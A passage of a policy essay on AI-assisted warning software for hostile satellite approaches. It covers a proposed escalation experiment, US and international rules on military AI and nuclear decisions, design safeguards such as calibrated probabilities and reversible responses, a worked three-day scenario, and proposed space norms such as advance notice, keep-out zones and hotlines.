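### An experiment with matched crises

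A controlled experiment could test whether interpretation software makes escalation more likely. Researchers would write crisis scenarios, each about an approaching satellite, and randomly assign teams of officers and officials to three groups. Every team would see the same tracks, news and diplomatic messages. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see a firm label of "hostile" or "benign," and the third would also see a calibrated probability that the maneuver is hostile.

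Organizers could guarantee that the displayed probabilities were calibrated, which nobody can do for real satellites. If the display gave a 20% chance of hostility, they would make the satellite hostile at random, one time in five. The firm label would come from the same program and read "hostile" whenever the probability exceeded 50%, so it would sometimes be wrong, and researchers could see what teams did when that happened. Most satellites should be harmless, and teams should play several crises, including some in which nothing happens, so that they do not expect an attack every time.

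The other country should follow a script with a set reply to each possible move, because differences between opposing players could hide the effect of the labels. Before the first game, researchers would rank the possible responses, from a telephone call or an evasive burn up to jamming or disabling the satellite. They would then count how often teams took a dangerous step against a harmless satellite and how often they failed to protect their own from a hostile one. Some crises should last for simulated days and others for minutes, to test whether teams use extra time to check the software or just wait.

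The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose 30% of teams with no label take a dangerous step against a harmless satellite, and a firm label raises this to 50%. If each team played one crisis, researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With four people per team, that is more than 1,100 people for all three groups. Having each team play several crises would reduce the number, but researchers would still need more than the four teams in the 2016 exercise.

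None of the games described here made this comparison. The survey experiments by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg varied whether people or AI had analyzed the intelligence, but no opponent responded to the participants' choices. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which AI improved what combat vehicles' crews knew about their surroundings, but it concerned small ground battles in which both sides were already fighting. League and Dawson have proposed a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to test whether the goals or the list of moves causes escalation. Researchers could add the three kinds of warning to such a study with little extra work. The results would apply only to models, but they could expose flaws in the scenarios before anyone recruited a thousand people.

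## How warning software is supervised

No experiment has yet shown whether warning software makes escalation more likely, but armed forces already use such software and have to supervise it. Most existing rules concern the decision to use force and barely cover the programs that shape what officials believe when they make that decision.

### Rules for weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases. The defense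 act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on waivers, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. AGORA, a database of AI rules, summarizes a provision that gives the defense secretary 30 days to notify Congress of a waiver and explain it. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the CIA.

The directive covers targeting software that is part of a weapon system, but not unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities. A program would therefore need a review if it ran on an armed guard satellite and chose which approaching craft to disable. A separate program that gave the same craft an intent score of 0.9 probably would not need one, even if an officer ordered the same attack because of the score.

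In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, by September 3. Two weeks after that deadline, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still cited the 2023 directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing procedures for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should regulate, as a weapon in its own right, the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That change would cover warning programs that feed directly into targeting, but perhaps not those that only alert an analyst.

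NSPM-11 is broader than the directive because it applies to AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies. It calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But its main purpose is to speed up adoption. It sets no limit on false alarms and does not require developers to show that a program's probabilities are calibrated.

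### Rules for nuclear decisions

The defense act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political commitment with no means of verification. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, a term that normally includes early warning. The United States and Russia voted against it.

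A president could order a launch because of a machine's false alarm and still comply with both the American policy and the statement with Xi. The Biden administration's October 2024 guidance came closer to preventing this. It barred agencies from removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and warning is part of informing them. The guidance accompanied a memorandum, NSM-25. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance" and does not mention nuclear weapons. The clearest public rule on nuclear warning software therefore appears to have lapsed in June 2026, although the classified annex that NSPM-11 orders may contain a replacement.

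Congress has considered filling some of these gaps. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require a way for humans to intervene and records of how systems select targets. The draft largely follows a bill introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill's rules on human judgment cover any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon uses, with some exemptions, which is broad enough to include a warning program. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand explicitly lists nuclear command and intelligence among "high-consequence" uses of AI.

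These remain proposals. On July 23, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its defense bill (BillTrack50, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in the text dated December 8.

### Separating capability, opportunity and intent

None of these rules specifies what a warning should contain. A single intent score often mixes up what a satellite could do, how soon it could do it, and how likely its operator is to intend it. This is how a Japanese cargo ship on its way to the space station scored 0.96. A better report would have listed three findings: the ship could damage the station by hitting it, it could arrive within a minute, and it was almost certainly making a scheduled delivery.

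Reporting findings separately also helps officials see which parts of a warning they can trust. Developers can check an estimated arrival time against tracking data, but not a probability of intent. The captain of USS Sides separated capability from intent in a similar way in 1988. One good judgment is weak evidence for a general rule, but separate reporting adds little work because programs already calculate most of the parts. It is still a proposal, since the research programs described earlier usually combine the parts into one number.

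### Keeping benign explanations open

A firm "hostile" label looks the same whether the probability behind it is 51% or 99%. It also discourages people from looking for other explanations, as the label "assumed enemy" may have done aboard the USS Vincennes. A warning should give a range of probabilities and list the benign explanations that still fit the evidence.

American intelligence analysts already work under a rule of this kind. A Stanford Law School article cites the intelligence community's analytic standards, which require analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The standards also define terms as ranges of probability, so that "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Applying them to software would be a modest extension. The article also suggests combining Bayesian networks, which can calculate with incomplete evidence, with language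 models that explain the results. The explanation should then list only evidence that the network used.

Each explanation of a maneuver should come with an observation that would count against it. The trackers of Kosmos 2612 did this when they calculated where it would drift by October 24 if its engine stayed off. Without such a test, analysts can reinterpret "inspection" or "attack" to fit whatever the satellite does next.

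### Responses that officials can undo

Under the threshold formula, different responses require different probabilities, so each alert level should lead to a specific step that officials can undo. The first step might be to point more telescopes at the approaching craft and call its operator, and a later one might be to move communications to other satellites. No alert level should lead to disabling the craft, which should require a separate decision by national leaders.

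Missile-warning crews have long used graded alerts, but the incidents of 1980 revealed two weaknesses. Some steps, such as starting bomber engines, were reversible but conspicuous, and another government could have read them as preparations for war. Alerts also lasted too long because Strategic Air Command was slow to stand down after NORAD had rejected a warning. Alerts that expire unless an officer renews them would reduce this delay. The rules for responding to satellite approaches are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether space commands use a similar system.

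### Confirmation from an independent source

The best evidence that independent confirmation works also comes from missile warning. Standard practice there is still to confirm an attack with two different types of sensor, which is called dual phenomenology, and this helped crews reject the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Satellite-tracking programs often share the same data, so each alert should list the original source of every piece of evidence, and officials should count each source only once, even if several programs repeat it.

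A second sensor can confirm that a satellite maneuvered, but not why. To confirm the motive, officials need a different kind of source, such as intercepted commands, intelligence on the satellite's builder or an answer from its operator. These sources may be unavailable or misleading, so requiring confirmation of motive before any response would leave satellites unprotected. It makes more sense to require it only for steps that could do serious harm if the alarm were false.

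### Who may change the threshold

In a crisis, commanders will want more sensitive alarms, which catch more attacks but also give more false warnings. The extra false warnings may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is a telephone call, but terrible if it is an attack.

Deciding whether to change the software's alarm threshold requires two judgments, which different people should make. Intelligence analysts should estimate how common attacks have become, using evidence that does not come from the alarms. Weighing the loss of a satellite against an unnecessary confrontation is a political judgment. Commanders who must answer for their satellites may give too little weight to the confrontation, so a senior official outside their chain of command should approve any change. The approval should name the satellites it covers and expire after a day or two.

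NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not specify which officer may adjust an alert threshold. The case for a firm rule rests mainly on Schelling's model of reciprocal fear rather than on any recorded satellite crisis.

### Testing against deception

Ordinary tests use satellites that do not try to fool the software, but a real opponent might. Testers should give a team of specialists the alert rules and a realistic fuel budget, then ask them to find the closest approach that raises no alarm and to cause as many false alarms as they can. The intent score by He and colleagues would do badly on the first test because a gradual approach keeps the score low.

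The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against "adaptive adversaries." But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. CSET also recommends rigorous tests for AI in space operations and software that outsiders can audit. A test team that knows the software's rules will make it look worse than it would against an opponent who doesn't know them, so testers should also report results for a team that has to discover the rules by maneuvering.

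### Reviewing every alarm

NORAD kept no records of its smaller equipment errors before June 1980, which made patterns hard to see. A useful log would include the data the software had at the time, its version, the threshold, the probability it gave, what analysts believed beforehand and what officials did. If a satellite's approach ends without incident, its purpose should be recorded as "unknown" unless someone has learned it. Otherwise, developers may later train software on attack rehearsals mislabeled as harmless.

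Reviewing every alarm is practical. The detector described earlier raised 1,018 alarms in 20,000 approaches. At 15 minutes each, one analyst could review them in about 255 hours, or between six and seven working weeks. Reviewers would learn a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about missed attacks, because only one of the other 18,982 approaches was hostile. They would have to use simulated attacks to learn what the detector misses.

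The Senate draft would create a repository of failures and near misses. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents in the Pentagon. Both proposals depend on how an incident is defined. A false alarm that an analyst dismisses in a minute may not seem worth reporting, but the six-second display error of May 28, 1980, came from the same fault as the alerts a few days later.

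### An approach over three days

Suppose a foreign inspection satellite is 1,500 km along the geostationary belt from an American missile-warning satellite. A burn of about 2 m/s sets it drifting toward the American satellite at 500 km a day, and its operator has announced nothing. The two countries are in a dispute but not fighting. Intelligence analysts estimate from troop movements and diplomatic reports that 1 in 100 such approaches would be an attack.

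| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Late on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 40 km, and holding |
| Capability | Can photograph and collide; may carry a jammer | No change | No change |
| Opportunity | A day away, with another 4 m/s | A day away, with another 2 m/s | An hour away, with 11 m/s |
| Probability of attack | 16% | 18% | 7% |
| Response | Call the operator, add telescopes, plan an evasive burn | Check other warning satellites, prepare backups | Keep the burn ready, continue watching |

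On the first day, the software raises an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19, which increases the probability of an attack from 1% to 16%. By the second day, the satellite's operator has not answered. If 90% of attackers and 80% of peaceful operators would stay silent, the silence raises the probability only to 18%. The software flags the approach again, but analysts do not count the repeated alarm as new evidence. A regional commander asks for a more sensitive threshold on all American satellites. The responsible official approves it only for the warning satellites, for 48 hours.

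On the third day, trackers establish that no foreign satellite is approaching any of the other warning satellites. An attacker who wanted to blind the system would probably have to disable several at once. If analysts would expect to find no other approaches in 30% of attacks and 90% of peaceful cases, the probability of an attack drops to 7%. That evening the approaching satellite brakes and stops 40 km away. It could now arrive in an hour, but an inspection satellite would do the same, so the probability stays at 7%.

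These figures depend heavily on the starting estimate. If one such approach in 1,000 is an attack, the final probability is 0.7%, and if one in 20 is, it is 27%. Suppose an evasive burn would do 100 units of harm by interrupting missile warning, and losing the satellite would do 1,000. The threshold for the burn is then about 9%. The probability was above that on the first day, but the approaching spacecraft was at least a day away, so the commander had time to wait for more evidence. By the third day the best estimate was below the threshold, but the top of the range was well above it, so the commander kept the burn ready.

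If analysts had carelessly counted the same program's alarm as new evidence each day, they would have reached 78% on the second day and 99% on the third. The third-day figure exceeds the 90% threshold used earlier for disabling a satellite.

The plan should also cover a sudden failure. If the warning satellite stopped transmitting on the third night, officers would have to check the radars and remaining satellites for missiles before treating the loss of signal as the start of a nuclear attack. Even a deliberate attack on the satellite might have a conventional military purpose.

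### Time, known thresholds and human reviewers

In the three-day case, the defender has the hours that the checks take, and most of the checks can run simultaneously. But a missile from the ground could arrive in under ten minutes, which leaves no time to telephone anyone. For such attacks, officials would have to approve limited protective steps in advance, such as an evasive burn, and accept that some will be unnecessary.

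An opponent who knows the alarm threshold can also keep a satellite just short of triggering it. To prevent this, governments can publish the general rules but keep the numbers secret or vary them. If software picks its alarm distance at random between 10 and 50 km for each encounter, a satellite waiting at 12 km will set it off 95% of the time. The drawback is more alarms about harmless satellites nearby. Opponents could still cause false alarms on purpose, but they would gain less if each alarm led only to minor, reversible steps.

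The hardest objection is that the people who approve the software's conclusions may not really control it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Oliverio reports. Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. The admiral who approved the Vincennes engagement was in a similar position, because he had only the ship's own reports to go on.

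Reviewers need their own access to the sensor data, enough time to use it, and permission to reject an alarm without harming their careers. Supervisors can measure whether the review works by mixing false alarms into exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. They should run these exercises on a computer separate from the live warning system, to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

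## Agreements that make approaches easier to read

In the three-day case, the approaching satellite's operator never answered the telephone. Analysts learned almost nothing from this, because 80% of peaceful operators would also have stayed silent. If governments had agreed to answer such calls, and only 10% of peaceful operators still ignored them, silence would have raised the probability of an attack from 16% to 63%, and an answer would have lowered it to 2%. The agreement would require no new sensors, because it would work by changing how peaceful operators behave.

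But an attacker can also answer a call with a cover story. If attackers did this as often as peaceful operators gave true explanations, the call would again not help tell them apart. A rule is more useful if it requires something hard to fake, such as staying far away or following a published path that trackers can check. Secure World Foundation (2019) thought an attack under cover of a repair mission was unlikely, because norms, standard procedures and good tracking would immediately expose any deviation. That is plausible for a commercial repair craft on an agreed route, but a military inspection satellite usually has no published route against which trackers could check its movements.

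### What existing rules require

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A state must consult others before any activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their peaceful use of space. A state that fears such interference from another state's plans may request consultations. The approaching state therefore decides whether it has to consult anyone, and Samson notes that each state also decides what "due regard" means.

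Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, finds no explicit duty in international law to announce an approach or keep a certain distance. This gives some support to Russian commentator Yuri Knutov's claim that the flight to ICEYE-X36 was lawful, though passing within a few hundred meters of a working satellite is hard to reconcile with the duty of due regard. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden (2022), in *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit*, knew of no case in which a country had called a close approach to its satellite illegal.

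In 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told American forces to maintain "safe separation and safe trajectory" in orbit, but he did not specify a distance, and the instruction does not bind other countries.

Companies that repair and refuel satellites have more detailed guidance, including the ISO standard *Space systems — Rendezvous and Proximity Operations (RPO) and On Orbit Servicing (OOS)* (2022). In the typical commercial approach that Johnson and colleagues describe, the servicing craft follows a path on which it will miss its client if it loses contact with the ground, and it pauses at set points until a person approves the next step. Trackers could look for both features. Military operators have reasons to approach quickly and in poor light instead, because the target then has less chance to notice and react.

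### Talks at the United Nations

In 2023, Russia blocked the report of an earlier UN working group on space threats. According to Breaking Defense's *Russia spikes UN effort on norms to reduce space threats* (2023), Konstantin Vorontsov, who led the Russian delegation, said the group had ignored Moscow's positions and that "responsible behavior" was not a legitimate basis for rules. China, Iran and Venezuela were among the few countries that supported these objections. Most delegations disagreed and backed an informal summary by the chair.

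The current group, open to all UN members, combines two rival plans, one for voluntary norms and one for a binding treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, or 40 days in all. Delegates spent the first session arguing about procedure. At the second, they agreed to discuss voluntary and binding measures on separate tracks, which Samson and West called cautious progress.

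Close approaches were on the agenda at the group's July 2026 session. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) reports that Pakistan proposed treaty text and norms that cover uncoordinated approaches. The paper is VCDNP's account of an event the Vienna research center held during the session. The group's recommendations are due in mid-2028.

Reitmann (2026), in *The Space Norms Atlas*, counts about 150 norms that states have proposed in UN talks since 2012. The obstacle to agreement is political. In 2025, for example, the United States voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, objecting to its mention of a Russian and Chinese draft treaty that Washington considers a failure.

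The approach to ICEYE-X36 has prompted proposals but no new agreement. Nine days after the closest pass, Pultarova's *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks* (2026) reported that Astroscale, a company known for removing space debris, wanted to adapt its technology to guard satellites. Astroscale would profit from this, and Johnson and colleagues warn that a rival might mistake a guard for a weapon. On November 5, experts from Astroscale and UK Space Command joined the Vienna center in briefing UN delegations on how to reduce the risks of uninvited approaches, Reitmann's center reports. But by early December, the working group had finished its second year with few results, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). The group is not scheduled to discuss close approaches again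 until the end of 2027.

### Advance notice and consent

Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) asks states to consider announcing maneuvers and close approaches in advance "where possible" and to refrain from approaching other countries' satellites without consent. It suggests sending notices through the UN under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which already covers sharing information about space activities. The UN would pass each notice to every member, whereas other countries might overlook a notice posted on a national website.

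*Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026) proposes a narrower draft that would require the owner's agreement only for operations involving physical contact, such as docking. States would also publish the timing and path of approaches that are part of military tests or exercises. Under these two rules, an ordinary inspection flight without contact would need neither notice nor consent. The ICEYE-X36 approach, which Aviation Week calls nonconsensual, would therefore not have broken the consent rule, though it might have broken the draft's separate rule against paths that risk a collision.

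Dickey and Gleason (2024), writing for The Aerospace Corporation, list four candidates for the next security norm. One is to avoid physical contact "(or rendezvous)" without consent, which leaves open whether the norm would cover rendezvous. That choice matters a great deal to armed forces. The United States, Russia and China could continue inspecting one another's satellites under a norm that covered only contact, but if it also covered rendezvous, all three would have to stop or break the rule.

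The main objection to advance notice is that it would spoil many inspections. Johnson and colleagues point out that contacting the target's owner beforehand could reveal the nature of a military or intelligence mission. An owner who knew when an inspection satellite would arrive could stop sensitive transmissions until it left.

A notice that gave the path and timing but not the purpose could still be useful, because trackers could see whether the satellite departed from its plan. The notice would also have to reach the people and programs that interpret the maneuver. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the people who had to interpret the launch.

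### Distances and keep-out zones

A minimum distance between satellites is easy to understand but difficult to apply. In low orbit, two satellites whose paths cross at right angles pass each other at more than 10 km per second. One would cross a zone with a 50 km radius around the other in less than ten seconds, usually by coincidence. A sensible rule would therefore have to distinguish passing through a zone from staying in it.

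Zones defined by distance make more sense in the geostationary belt, where neighbors move slowly relative to one another, but the belt is crowded. The belt is about 265,000 km around, so 500 working satellites would be about 530 km apart on average. A zone extending 500 km each way would give a day's warning of a satellite drifting at 500 km a day, but it would usually contain about two neighbors. A 50 km zone would contain far fewer but give only 2.4 hours' warning.

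Russia's Luch satellite came within 12.5 km of the French-Italian satellite Athena-Fidus in November 2017. Johnson and colleagues note that a Pakistani satellite, Paksat 1R, was stationed about 150 km from Athena-Fidus, by its listed position, and that France did not complain about it. France probably regarded it as an ordinary communications satellite that had been there for some time. A rule based only on distance would have to exempt such neighbors.

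The idea of keep-out zones dates from the 1980s, when Albert Wohlstetter and Brian Chow proposed dividing the geostationary belt into American and Soviet zones. Chow later suggested zones around individual satellites instead. A satellite that entered one without permission would face closer scrutiny and possibly self-defense measures. Johnson and colleagues doubt such zones would stop an attack, but think they could provide some warning and help a government press for the removal of an inspector satellite.

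The legal objection is that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim any part of space as their own. Article VIII lets a state keep control of its satellite, but not of the space around it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a state can't lawfully prevent others from approaching. This objection is strong against a zone that one country declares and enforces against everyone else, but much weaker against a treaty in which countries agree to restrict their own satellites, because none of them would have to claim ownership of space.

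Keep-out zones would still face a political objection. As of 2022, neither the United States nor France had publicly sought them, although both had complained about Russian approaches. The United States would also have to limit its own GSSAP inspection flights if it wanted reciprocal protection.

Missile-warning satellites are the best candidates for an exception, because misreading an approach to one could have nuclear consequences. Samson suggests concentrating on militarily sensitive satellites in geostationary orbit. Reitmann's draft asks states not to interfere harmfully with missile-warning systems, but does not forbid approaching them. Adding a minimum distance would make the rule easier to check, since trackers can measure an approach before any damage occurs. A minimum distance would work less well in low orbit, where the United States is adding many missile-tracking satellites whose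 paths other spacecraft constantly cross.

Governments could also define the limit by delta-v and time instead of distance. For example, they might agree not to park a satellite where a burn of 10 m/s would bring it to a warning satellite within six hours. This would address Samson's objection that distance is often a poor measure of threat. Trackers could check compliance from the two orbits without knowing how much fuel the parked satellite carried, but diplomats and the public would find the rule harder to understand than a distance limit.

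### Hotlines and shared tracking data

A hotline requires less agreement than a keep-out zone, because neither side has to accept limits on where it flies. Reitmann's draft would have civilian, commercial and military operators publish contact details and reply to one another promptly. Dickey and Gleason include security-related communication methods among their four candidate norms. A rule requiring prompt replies might have helped in 2015, when Intelsat complained that Russia had not answered its questions about a Luch satellite.

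Governments sometimes refuse to talk even when a crisis line exists. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Chinese officials have argued that crisis channels could encourage close American surveillance by making it less risky. That objection has some merit, but refusing to talk makes it harder to correct a mistake about an approach already under way.

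Shared tracking data would help governments discuss the same events. Johnson and colleagues propose an international repository that includes rivals. They expect that a partly closed system would be easier to agree on than a public one, because better tracking exposes secret missions. They also want the US military to stop leading negotiations on data-sharing agreements, which it has mostly made with one country at a time.

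Participants in a shared database would also have to agree on data standards and decide whose measurements to trust when they conflict. Secure World Foundation (2026) told the UN's committee on peaceful uses of space that information that changes often needs faster systems than information that stays the same. Even if these problems were solved, ground telescopes may be unable to distinguish two geostationary satellites several kilometers apart, so the database could confirm an approach without showing its final stage.

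### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Samson suggests talks like those that led to the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

Under the agreement, each navy could still watch the other. Ships on surveillance had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and could not endanger or hamper the ships they were watching. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side generally had to give three to five days' notice of actions at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and delegations met every year to review them. The agreement set no minimum distance,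 and later talks failed to produce one.

US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But relations between the two countries had also changed, so the agreement may not fully explain the decline. It did not prevent tense encounters during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The two countries disagreed about passage through territorial waters, an issue the agreement had not settled.

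The ban on simulated attacks worked by making peaceful behavior look different from preparation for war. Some rules for orbit could do the same. Reitmann's draft would bar states from using lasers to interfere with other satellites' optical sensors, much as the naval agreement restricted searchlights. It would also bar them from releasing objects in ways that threaten other spacecraft. Governments could also require inspection satellites to stay on paths that would miss the target if their engines failed.

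Other parts of the 1972 agreement are harder to copy in orbit. A ship's captain can see another ship's guns, signal to its crew and turn away within minutes. A satellite operator may be unable to tell whether a robotic arm is for repairs or attack, and has to plan around fuel and orbital motion. The agreement also had only two parties, whereas rules for orbit need to include China and private companies. Jenkins, a space policy researcher, also considers the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary agreement that includes the American and Chinese navies.

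### When ambiguity helps

Clearer rules can have a drawback, because a government that wants to avoid a confrontation may prefer not to know, or not to admit, that a rival has provoked it. During the Korean War, American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were fighting their aircraft but kept quiet. The political scientist Austin Carson argues that such secrecy can help rivals limit a war by reducing public pressure to escalate. A government could similarly dismiss an ambiguous satellite approach as an inspection, but would find that harder if the approach had openly broken a treaty.

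Public tracking reduces this freedom. France waited more than nine months after Luch's closest recorded approach to Athena-Fidus before disclosing it. In October 2026, a private tracker reported Kosmos 2612's approach as it happened, and the United States complained at the UN three days after the closest pass. Tracking is only one possible reason for the faster response, since Kosmos 2612 also came much closer to its target than Luch did, and that target was serving a country at war with Russia.

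But tracking does not establish the motive for a maneuver, so the general who heads the Space Force could still describe the approach to ICEYE-X36 as a message after American officials had called it reckless. Governments can therefore keep some freedom to respond with restraint even if everyone can see the maneuver. An agreement could protect that freedom by requiring governments to ask for an explanation of a breach before they make a public accusation or take a military step.

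Deliberate ambiguity is also risky for the side that creates it. A government may expect its rival to overlook an approach, but the rival's warning software may give the approach a high score and alert a commander who assumes it is hostile. Ambiguity is most useful when leaders on both sides want to avoid escalation and have time to talk, and least useful near a missile-warning satellite.

### When governments keep breaking a rule

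Breaking a rule stops being a useful warning sign if peaceful operators often do it too. Suppose a rule requires operators to announce approaches, and there are 100 approaches a year, one of them hostile. Companies make 80 and announce them all, while armed forces make the other 20, including the hostile one, and announce none. An unannounced approach then has a 1 in 20 chance of being hostile. But anyone who knew the satellite was military would already have estimated 1 in 20, so the missing notice adds no information. If armed forces announced 18 of their 19 peaceful approaches, an unannounced approach would have a 1 in 2 chance of being hostile.

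Repeated breaches also change what governments consider normal. Johnson and colleagues argue that uninvited approaches by the United States, Russia and China already make the practice seem acceptable. A new agreement would not automatically reverse this. In January 2023, China and the Philippines agreed on a notification system for rocket launches, but Chinese debris kept falling in Philippine waters. Raju reports that after another incident in August 2025, the Philippines asked for more specific notice of where debris would land.

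A narrow rule that governments will keep is more informative than a broad one that they routinely ignore. A ban on approaching missile-warning satellites would leave armed forces free to inspect most other spacecraft, so they would have less reason to break it. Publishing tracking data after every breach, including breaches by allies, would make it harder for violations to become normal unnoticed.

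Warning software designed when breaches were rare would overstate the danger once they became common. Its developers should estimate how often peaceful operators break each rule, separately for companies and armed forces, and revise those estimates as behavior changes.
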